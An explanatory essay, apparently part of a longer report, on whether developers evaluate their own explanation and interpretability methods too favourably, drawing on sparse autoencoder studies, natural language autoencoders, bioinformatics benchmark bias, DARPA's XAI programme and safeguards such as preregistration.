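Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores did not capture. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The researchers say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They originally called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the new title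 focuses on the failings of the measures instead.

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which label scores did separate trained from random networks with a single layer. In their own tests, random versions of the smaller Pythia models also got relatively low scores. Another study found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in chess may not correspond to rare, distinct signals as words do. The results of the random control are therefore most worrying for large language models, which are also the models people most want to explain.

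Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researchers know which features they put in. In this test, three of the four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation. Heap and colleagues had recovered artificial features almost perfectly in a toy experiment with the right settings. But nobody can check the settings this way on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

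### DeepMind's negative results

Developers do not always judge their own methods favorably. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had designed new versions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released a large public collection of them called Gemma Scope. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and announced that they were giving fundamental research on the method a lower priority.

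The researchers had tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They used two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One kind read a small number of latents from a sparse autoencoder, and the other read the original activations directly. The researchers tested both on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training.

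The direct probes were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. The team had expected the autoencoder to help, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts and so should work better on new ones.

Several features of this test made a negative result possible. The researchers knew which prompts were harmful, so they did not have to judge whether a latent's label looked right. They used new jailbreaks, which could prove their expectation wrong. They also compared the autoencoder probes with a method that took little compute and worked very well. If they had compared the probes only with guessing, they could have reported a success.

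They published the results as an informal post because they did not think the work suited a paper. Other teams may have similar results that they never wrote up, so this example cannot show how often developers are this frank.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), to which two members of the DeepMind team also contributed, reached a similar conclusion across a wider range of tasks. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for several purposes, such as finding poor-quality data, but simple methods then achieved similar results. The researchers say autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks.

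In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because, they write, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" But they kept looking for better baselines while SAEs were ahead. Their account is good evidence that developers can want a result and still test it properly, and that a weak baseline would have let Kantamneni and Engels report the result they wanted.

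### Models that describe activations in sentences

A label for a neuron or latent is meant to hold for any text. By 2026, researchers were also training language models to describe the activations at one point in a particular text. An activation oracle answers questions about these activations, such as whether the model represents the user as a child, while a natural language autoencoder describes them without being asked a question.

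Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the second method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation (here the whole list of numbers at one layer for one token) into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the difference, which the researchers measure as

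fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

For three Claude models, this was between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the team counts it as "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

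Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make many false claims about the text, and that this did not improve with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text. They had no text against which to check the more interesting claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

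The method has nevertheless led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, often before there was any sign of this in the prompt. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

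In another test, the model was writing a couplet and seemed to be planning to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of the model's activations to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

Šekrst and Geld, who had no part in developing the method, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. The description "the man waving from the sea" may likewise pick out one photograph from a pile even if the man is drowning. They grant that experiments such as the rabbit one show a causal link, but say that the state involved need not be what the description calls it. For instance, an activation described as suspicion of being tested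 may only record that the prompt looks artificial. Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often descriptions are wrong in this way.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring explanation by testing whether these tools help someone predict how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or both.

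The study began with odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the code's two parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", the model made the mistake only once in 30. An AI agent ran thousands of such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to judge whether an edit would change a behaviour, given either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

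None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings to improve each tool's results, without success. This search for favourable settings makes the negative result more convincing, although it would have made a positive one less so.

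The descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But they stated that this part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools may still be useful for other purposes, since they helped in earlier auditing exercises, in which researchers train a model to hide a behaviour and an investigator tries to find it. Predicting the effect of an edit may also require information that the activations do not contain.

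An activation oracle can also fail to report a concept that a simple probe detects in the activations, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). An auditor should therefore not conclude that a concept is absent just because the oracle doesn't report it.

A developer again helped create the most recent tests, from November 2026. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tasks with known answers for the small model Qwen3-8B. Dan Mossing had earlier co-written both OpenAI's neuron paper and Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders.

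One task was to infer facts about a writer, such as their native language. Qwen was almost always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writer's text, so the descriptions contained knowledge that Qwen could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions add less when a stronger model can read the text.

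All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose early in training, but some then fell while the reconstruction score kept improving. The later descriptions were worse at revealing when a book was written, or how the model might have solved a maths problem. A developer who followed only the reconstruction score would have seen steady progress and kept training.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by having Claude Opus 4.8 penalise them. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vaguer, and so harder to prove wrong, like broad neuron labels. For example, "Korean language club" became "language or cultural participation". A short penalty phase at the end of training worked better, making the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded most of the evaluations, so Anthropic's model helped both to train the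 improved version and to judge it. Bazzani and Mossing have released their code, so an outside group could repeat the tests with a different judge.

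## New methods in their authors' papers and in later comparisons

The best measurement of how far developers overrate their own methods comes from computational biology and concerns software for cleaning up laboratory data, not AI explanations. It matters here because individual cases of developers being strict or lenient with their own explainers cannot show how common leniency is.

### The same two methods, compared twice

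*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examines methods for processing raw readings from a chip that measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the human genome. Researchers had proposed dozens of these methods, often in papers that compared the new method with older ones.

Suppose a paper introduces method B and compares it with an older method, A. Its authors want B to win. Other researchers later introduce method C and compare it with both. They want C to win, but have no obvious reason to care whether B beats A. Buchka and colleagues therefore treated the later comparison of A and B as neutral, as they did studies that only compared existing methods.

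From 27 papers, they extracted 19 pairs of methods that both kinds of paper had compared, and counted how often the newer method won.

| Unit of counting | In the paper introducing the newer method | In neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half. The second row includes tests that covered only some of a paper's methods, which raised the number of pairs to 28.

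If the newer methods had won as often in their own papers as they did in neutral comparisons, they would have won about 12 of the 19 comparisons instead of 18. They still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so they were somewhat better on average. Their authors reported individual tests that the new method lost, but almost always concluded that it was better overall.

New methods should often beat old ones if a field is making progress, so a high win rate alone is not evidence of bias. Buchka and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the same pairs of methods in the papers that introduced the newer method and in later neutral papers. If the newer method really is better, it should tend to win in both. This control is a little weaker because some pairs count more than others in the neutral rate. Each pair supplies one of the 19 comparisons from the introducing papers, but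 a pair that many later papers tested supplies many of the 77 neutral comparisons, so a few popular pairs may have shifted that rate.

Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative and list several other limits. They did not search the literature systematically. They recorded which method won but not by how much. Many papers tested a method as one step in a longer procedure, and the other steps differed between papers. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlap. Most worryingly, the person who extracted the results was not blinded. He knew which papers introduced a method and expected the results in those papers to favour it, which may have affected how he read unclear charts. Such misreadings would favour the study's conclusion, though they would have to be very common to produce a gap of 30 percentage points.

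A similar pattern appears in research on SMOTE, a technique for data in which one class, such as fraud, is rare. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. For *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to extract results from papers on SMOTE and its many variants, and checked the agents' work. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 ranked their own method best. The exception was the only study with a protocol registered in advance.

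In these papers, the new method beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. But in an independent benchmark of 85 such methods on 104 data sets, the best one beat SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than the methylation study because the two results cover different methods, and the first measures how often a method won while the second measures by how much. A method could win most of its comparisons by tiny margins without any bias.

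### Why new methods do well in their own papers

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined 55 papers that compared methods for sorting data into classes. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of them concluded that it was worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

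Boulesteix and colleagues and Buchka and colleagues both suggest that developers look for programming errors when their own new method does badly but not when a rival does, so they fix only the errors that hurt their own method. This is the proposed cause closest to confirmation bias as psychologists define it.

Tuning can have a similar effect. Developers usually improve a method by trying variants on a few data sets. If they report results on the same data sets, the final version will look better than it would on new ones. They may also tune their own method much more thoroughly than its rivals. Intharah and colleagues describe a SMOTE variant whose authors chose its settings from 294 combinations but tried only two for SMOTE itself. Developers can also pick favourable data sets, leave out the strongest rival or choose flattering charts.

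Even a developer who avoids all this may know the standard data sets well enough to design a method that suits them. For such reasons, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that readers should treat a method's first evaluation as provisional. In 106 of the 115 articles they surveyed from two biostatistics journals, the authors gave the first evaluation of their own new method. The other nine dealt solely with existing methods.

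Published results can be over-optimistic even if every developer is careful. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that try the same bad idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth does nothing wrong but gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it appears to work. Readers see only the two apparent successes.

The gap that Buchka and colleagues measured shows that papers introducing a method are too optimistic on average. Confirmation bias, ambition, luck and the preferences of journals may all contribute to the gap, but the measurement doesn't separate their effects.

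### Swapping the tests

Anne-Laure Boulesteix, a statistician in Munich, co-wrote the 2013 plea, the methylation study and the 2025 survey. Her group has campaigned for neutral comparisons, so it has some interest in finding that they are needed. But it also ran an experiment that complicates its case.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues took two methods for the same task and tested each with the data sets, rival methods and measures of success that the other's authors had used. They call this cross-design validation. They did it for two tasks: sorting cancer patients into groups that differ in survival or other clinical features, and finding genes that are more active in one set of samples than in another.

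| Method | Task | In its own authors' tests | In the other authors' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer groups | Clearly the best of four | Among the worst three of eight at finding survival differences |
| NEMO | Cancer groups | Best or joint best on the main counts | Best of four |
| SFMEB | Active genes | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Active genes | Good in most settings, but failed in some | Worse than every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

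Three of the four methods did worse in the other team's tests than in the papers that introduced them. The fourth, NEMO, still did well. Its authors had reused the design of a comparison they had published earlier, so they had less opportunity to choose tests that suited NEMO.

Nießl and colleagues then swapped the parts of each test separately and found that the data sets mattered most. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams had taken their data from the same public archive. The 34 cancer types in PINSPlus's tests included all ten in NEMO's. PINSPlus had found significant survival differences for nine of those ten when its authors prepared the data. It did much worse on the versions from NEMO's authors, who used different rules for missing values and for which measurements to keep.

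The experiment also revealed a bug in the software that scored SFMEB and its rivals. It sometimes inverted a score, so that 0.2 became 0.8. The bug had helped only the rivals, and SFMEB's lead grew when Nießl and colleagues corrected it. SFMEB's authors had missed an error that hurt their own case. This is still consistent with selective bug-hunting, since SFMEB was already ahead and they had little reason to look.

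Four methods are too few to establish a general rate. Nießl and colleagues do not accuse any researchers of rigging their tests. Their study could include only papers whose authors had published working code for the whole comparison, and such authors may be more careful than most.

They also point out that a method can do worse in someone else's tests because those tests do not suit its purpose. SFMEB's selling point is that it does not need normalisation, a delicate step that puts samples on a common scale. Its authors tested it on data where that step easily goes wrong, but MBCdeg's authors had no reason to do so. A method can therefore get worse results in a later study even if neither team was biased.

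### When outsiders use a method badly

Developers can also object that outsiders get poor results because they don't know how to use the method. Nießl and colleagues take this objection seriously, even when applied to their own experiment. They ran PINSPlus with its default settings, and its authors might have prepared the other team's data differently. They tried a second value for MBCdeg's main setting without improvement, but could not rule out that an expert would have found a better one.

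The objection also applies to the developers' own papers. Method B's developers are experts in B but usually outsiders to A, while the researchers who run the later neutral comparisons are normally outsiders to both. Some of the fall from 94.7% to 64.3% may therefore have happened because B lost the advantage of an expert user. If so, the original comparison was unfair to A, and still too optimistic about B to guide someone choosing between the two.

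Most people who use a method did not invent it, so they need to know whether it works well only when its inventor uses it. A test by competent outsiders is the way to find out. Nießl and colleagues suggest that such tests may be even more important than tests by experts.

A good method can still look bad if outsiders lack the skill to use it, especially if they put little effort into it. Boulesteix and colleagues warned in 2013 that authors who introduce a new method may neglect all of its rivals. Many of the comparisons that Buchka and colleagues counted as neutral come from papers that introduce another method. If such a paper compares two rivals, A and B, the neglect affects both, but it could hurt B more if B is harder to set up.

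A practical answer is to let developers set up their own methods, or check the outsiders' settings, while the outsiders choose the data and judge the results. Nießl and colleagues cite comparisons that involved developers in each of these ways. If a method does badly even when its developers set it up, they cannot blame the outsiders' lack of skill. A study could also run every method twice, once with its developers' settings and once with the outsiders', to measure how much skill matters.

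Complete neutrality is hard to find, because people who know a field well have often developed methods in it. Boulesteix and colleagues ask only that the authors be "reasonably neutral". They add that the comparison should be the paper's main purpose, and that the authors should choose methods, data sets and measures on rational grounds. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes a neutral and cumulative framework for testing statistical methods on simulated data, compares several methods, including one that its co-author František Bartoš helped to create. The paper discloses this, so readers can examine that method's results more closely.

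### Do explainers follow the same pattern?

Like the biologists, developers of explainers choose the tests, know their own method best and find it easier to publish a success. Their papers are probably also too optimistic on average. But the 30-point gap comes from one small area of biology, and there is no good reason to expect the same gap for explainers.

Developers of explainers lack a known right answer for almost every real model. This makes the comparison with biology less certain, though biologists have a milder form of the same problem. Buchka and colleagues note that some widely used measures of success for methylation data are of questionable relevance. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, recommends simulated data when the truth is unknown, because the researcher has built the right answer into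 the data. Without a right answer, developers of explainers have more freedom to choose a favourable test, which could make the gap larger.

It would also make the gap harder to interpret, because a later paper may rank the explainers differently just by using another faithfulness score or another replacement for the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) again found that changing the replacement can change the ranking.

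Researchers have made some broad comparisons of explainers that other people invented. One of the largest is *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), in which Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested 17 explainers, none of which they appear to have invented. They used 20 measures of faithfulness, stability under small changes, and simplicity, and ran the tests on images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which are shapes made of scattered points in space.

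The measures often disagreed. On images, LRP came first of 17 by one faithfulness measure and between 11th and 16th by the other ten.

Klein and colleagues also compared their results with 18 earlier studies. The earlier studies disagreed with each other about Grad-CAM, and the new results did not confirm earlier reports that LRP was highly faithful or that Integrated Gradients was not. These disagreements don't measure developers' bias, because the studies differed in their data and measures as well as in who ran them.

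Independent evaluators can overstate their results too. Klein and colleagues report that Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, was consistently among the best explainers for faithfulness and stability. Their results for images and scans support this, but on point clouds its average rank for faithfulness was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from random ranking. They also adjusted the explainers' settings "qualitatively", presumably by looking at the heatmaps, although they checked that the top five explainers still did well with other settings.

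Klein and colleagues found that rankings of explainers usually carried over from one data set or type of model to another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), another benchmark, found that they could change greatly. Klein and colleagues combined many more measures, which may have made their rankings steadier, but readers still have conflicting evidence on whether an explainer will work on a new model.

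Tests with known answers can settle more questions, at least for artificial models. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier for which they could work out each pixel's contribution. Guided Backprop was right about 70% of the pixels it marked as counting in favour of the output, but only 44% of those it marked as counting against it. SmoothGrad's figures were similar, at 70% and 47%. A network built by hand may behave differently from a trained one, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary models.

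In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) controlled which parts of an image could affect the output. This gave them a partial ground truth, because an explainer that highlights any other part must be wrong. They also propose a smoothing step that improves some explainers, so they are neutral evaluators of the original explainers but not of the smoothed versions.

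### A count for explainers

Nobody seems to have published a count like Buchka and colleagues' for explainers, and there may be few comparisons to count. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5% of which focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

A researcher could still make such a count by finding pairs of explainers that appear both in the paper introducing the newer one and in later papers by authors of neither. The methylation study suggests some improvements:

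- An assistant should replace the explainers' names with codes and remove the authors' names before anyone records which explainer won.
- The researcher should record the size of each win and give every pair equal weight, so that popular explainers do not dominate the result.
- Comparisons that use the same faithfulness score and settings in both papers should have their own count. Otherwise a change of measure could look like a developer's bias.

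Klein and colleagues have released their 378,000 scores, which would supply many of the neutral comparisons. Developers' scores for their own methods would be harder to find, since one in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues examined offered only hand-picked examples and no scores.

If the newer explainers won less often in the neutral papers, the researcher could take a few pairs of explainers and run each on the other's tests, as Nießl and colleagues did, with the developers setting up their own explainers. If the newer explainers still did worse, that would suggest the cause was the choice of tests or tuning on familiar data, rather than the later evaluators' lack of skill. The researcher could then run the same pairs on networks with known answers to see whether the developers or the later evaluators had been closer to the truth.

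## The DARPA programme and its government evaluator, 2017 to 2021

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was well placed to arrange a neutral comparison of explainers because it paid all the developers and could tell them what to test. In 2016 it planned to have several teams build explainable AI systems and a government evaluator test them all on the same problems. The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021, but the common tests never took place. The teams tested their own systems on their own problems, and the evaluator scored the design of their studies.

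### The plan

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), divided the work into two phases. For the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it had proposed. For the next 30 months, the teams would work on common problems in two areas, data analytics and autonomy. A data analytics system might help an intelligence analyst find events of interest in video and other data. An autonomy system might control a simulated drone and explain its decisions to an operator.

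In the second phase, the evaluator would define the problems, supply the test data and the human participants, measure how much the explanations helped, and analyse the results. It would also test existing machine learning techniques with a basic interface, so developers could not make their systems look good by choosing a weak comparison.

The developers would still have had some influence. DARPA expected the evaluator to consult them about the common problems and measures, and the choice of problems would depend partly on what the winning teams had proposed. But it wanted problems that suited several approaches, so that no project had a "unique, tailored problem". Gunning, the programme's manager, repeated the warning against tailored problems to prospective bidders the next day in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). He expected each team of developers to cost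 between $800,000 and $2 million a year.

### The teams and the evaluator

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 article by Gunning and Aha in *AI Magazine*, describes the eleven teams of developers that DARPA chose. Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluator was the US Naval Research Laboratory, where David Aha led the evaluation team.

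For the first phase, the laboratory and the psychologists wrote a template for the developers' own experiments, with four conditions:

- the new system with its explanations
- the same system without explanations
- the same system with partial explanations
- a standard system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model, which Lundberg's trial with anaesthetists had failed to do. The template had no placebo, and partial explanations are a weaker control because they still contain real information about the model. The psychologists also advised that the people who rate explanations against a checklist should not be the ones who built the system that produced them.

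The laboratory was more independent of the developers than of the programme. Both the laboratory and DARPA belong to the Department of Defense, and Aha wrote the 2019 article with DARPA's manager and with contributions from the teams' leaders. Gunning and Aha repeat some of the teams' claims without giving figures, such as the claim that one company's explanations "substantially improve user task performance".

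### What happened instead

In 2021, David Gunning, Eric Vorm, Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek published a retrospective on DARPA's programme. Gunning and then Turek had managed the programme, Vorm had led the evaluation team in its final year, and Wang had given DARPA technical support.

| | Plan in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the second phase | Common problems defined by the evaluator | Different problems for different teams |
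| Tests with users | The evaluator supplies participants and analyses results | Developers design and run their own studies |
| Evaluator's task in the final year | Compare the systems | Score the design of the studies |
| Psychology team | A computer model that predicts which explanations will work | Descriptive models only |

About 12,700 people took part in the developers' studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked through it alone, for instance on a crowd-work website. That is a lot of testing for a field in which, by Nauta and colleagues' count, only one in five papers introducing a method had included a study with users.

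Vorm's team at the laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to assess this work. It covered eight elements of each study: the task, the domain, the explanations, the interface that displayed them, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. The retrospective describes the system as quantitative but does not report the scores.

### What a design score can catch

Suppose a team builds a tool for intelligence analysts, shows it to a dozen students, and asks whether they liked the explanations. A reviewer with the laboratory's list would object to the choice of users, because students don't do the analysts' job, and to the measure, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. If the team had no control group, the reviewer would also object to the analysis. Such a review is most useful before the team collects data, while it can still fix the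 design. The retrospective does not make clear when the laboratory did its scoring.

A reviewer can judge that a task is realistic and a study well designed without knowing whether the team tried three realistic tasks and kept the one on which its explainer did best, or whether it left other studies out of its papers. Officials could have looked for omitted studies by comparing the published results with the study protocols, since a local ethics board and then a Defense Department office had to review the protocol for every study with human participants. No such comparison appears in the retrospective.

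A design score also can't show that a result is true, because a well-designed study can still produce a result by chance. The usual way to check is for someone else to repeat the study.

### Why DARPA dropped the common problems

Gunning, Vorm and their co-authors explain the change in one sentence, saying that trying different approaches on many kinds of problem soon seemed more valuable. They offer no evidence for this, and because they ran the programme, they had some interest in presenting the change as an improvement.

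It was reasonable not to give every team the same test. One team explained the flights of simulated drones, another recognised the steps in cooking videos, and a third analysed news and social media. A single test would have suited some systems much better than others, and a bad result might only have shown that a system was built for something else. The retrospective also concludes that different users need different explanations, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. A ranking from one problem might therefore have been little use elsewhere.

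But the original plan allowed for several problems in each area instead of requiring a single test, and the teams' choices already overlapped. In Gunning and Aha's list of first-phase problems, three of the six autonomy teams chose the strategy game StarCraft II, and four of the eight data-analytics teams chose answering questions about images or video. The laboratory could have set a common task for each of these groups and let the other teams keep their own problems. Teams could also have swapped problems, as Nießl and colleagues later did with the tests for biological methods.

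Because the teams did not work on shared problems, their results are hard to combine. If one team's explanations help radiologists and another's do not help people who play computer games, the difference could come from the explainer, the task or the users. This affects the general lessons that Turek draws from the studies in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. He reports that explanations improve people's performance only if the task is hard enough, that they help more when the AI is wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them can make people do worse. The last lesson fits the fraud analysts, who slowed down without becoming more accurate. The second is harder to reconcile with *HIVE*, whose participants tended to believe wrong predictions that came with an explanation, though both could be right about their own tasks. Turek's slides give no figures for these lessons, and the report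 they cite dates from May 2019, when the second phase had barely begun.

The field still lacks shared tests of this kind. Researchers met at a seminar in Germany in 2025 to work on experiment designs that other groups could reuse (Stumpf, Teso and Daly's seminar report, *Explainability in Focus*).

### Oregon State's studies

The team at Oregon State University tested its own explanations and published a disappointing result. In Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple war game that the team had built. At each of 14 decisions, the agent's tank had to attack something in one of four quarters of the map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with the explanation for their group:

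- no explanation
- saliency maps, which showed what parts of the game the agent's estimates depended on
- reward bars, which showed how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible attack
- both the maps and the bars

The team had some stake in the outcome, because one of its researchers, Alan Fern, had co-written the earlier paper that proposed reward bars as explanations.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The difference would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing all six pairs of groups, since 6 × 0.005 is 0.03. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. The reward bars helped some people notice a flaw in the agent, which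 expected to lose points for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants mentioned this, and all had seen the bars.

No group consistently made the best predictions, and none improved with practice. For three of the decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. Some people with both complained that there was too much to take in. Their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

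The more favourable result came from the measure that required more judgement. Anderson and colleagues wrote their scoring rules while reading the answers. Two researchers scored a fifth of the answers and agreed well, and then one scored the rest. They do not mention hiding which group an answer came from, which would have been difficult when people wrote about the reward bars. Scoring the predictions needed no such judgement, because the agent's choice was on record.

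A later summary by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describes what they tried after the disappointing result. They suspected that the first agent was hard to understand because it did not plan ahead. So they built a new game in StarCraft II and an agent that did plan, and displayed its plans as a tree of possible moves. Eleven people who saw the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from eleven people who saw a version without the planning. This is weak evidence of better understanding, since the tree also gave people more to comment on.

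The team then noticed that people had no method for working through the explanations, and adapted one from the US Army, the after-action review. Participants wrote down what they expected the agent to do, watched what it did, and wrote down why they thought it had done so. Those who used this routine filed an average of 13.2 reports of problems in the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference is evidence for the routine, not the explainer.

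Between the first study and the last, the team changed the game, the agent, the explanation and the measure of success. Dodge and colleagues give a sensible reason for each change, and they did not hide the result that prompted them. But a team that can keep changing its study has several chances to get a good result. Even a perfect design score for the last study would not show whether the routine also helps in the first game or with another team's system. Testing the routine on problems shared across teams could have settled the second question.

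### Outsiders test the heatmaps

Some of the Oregon State researchers had earlier helped invent a heatmap method for game-playing agents, which blurs a small part of the screen and measures how much the agent's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this method and two others on the same games. They first collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on such heatmaps. The researchers had done further experiments to check only three of these claims.

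Atrey and colleagues checked some claims of this kind on agents they had trained themselves. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a popular belief is that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The heatmap seemed to support this because it was bright around the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the brightness around the tunnel changed with its position, although an agent that recognised tunnels should have responded to it wherever it was.

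In another game, Amidar, enemies seemed to them brighter on the heatmap when close to the player. They measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and found at best a very weak relation. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference with any of the three methods. A reviewer of study designs could have told them to take these measurements but could not have told them what the results would be.

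## Fixing the protocol in advance and hiding the answer

A score for a study's design, like the one in DARPA's programme, can't reveal results that the team left out. Preregistration lets outsiders check for such omissions. Before collecting data, researchers write down their hypotheses, measures and analysis, and upload this plan to a site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which dates it. They can keep the plan private until they publish, so competitors can't copy the idea.

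### What each safeguard blocks

Preregistration mainly limits what developers can do after they see the results. Other safeguards apply when developers choose the test or when someone interprets the results.

| Safeguard | What happens | Bias it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Researchers file a dated plan before collecting data | Quietly switching to a more flattering measure or leaving out a bad result | The plan may describe a weak test |
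| Registered report | Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the result | Weak tests that the reviewers notice, and journals' preference for successes | Reviewers may share the researchers' assumptions |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers who disagree design one test together | Tests that suit one side | Both sides may overlook the same flaw |
| Blinding | The people who run or judge the test don't know which result to expect | Reading unclear results in favour of a preferred method | The test may still be weak |

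*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that registered reports are harder to organise than preregistration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried the format in 2020 and 2021. Adversarial collaboration would have suited the dispute over randomised heatmaps, in which several inventors of LRP criticised a test that their method did badly on. If they had first agreed with the test's inventors on what a good explainer should do, neither side could have blamed the other's choice of test.

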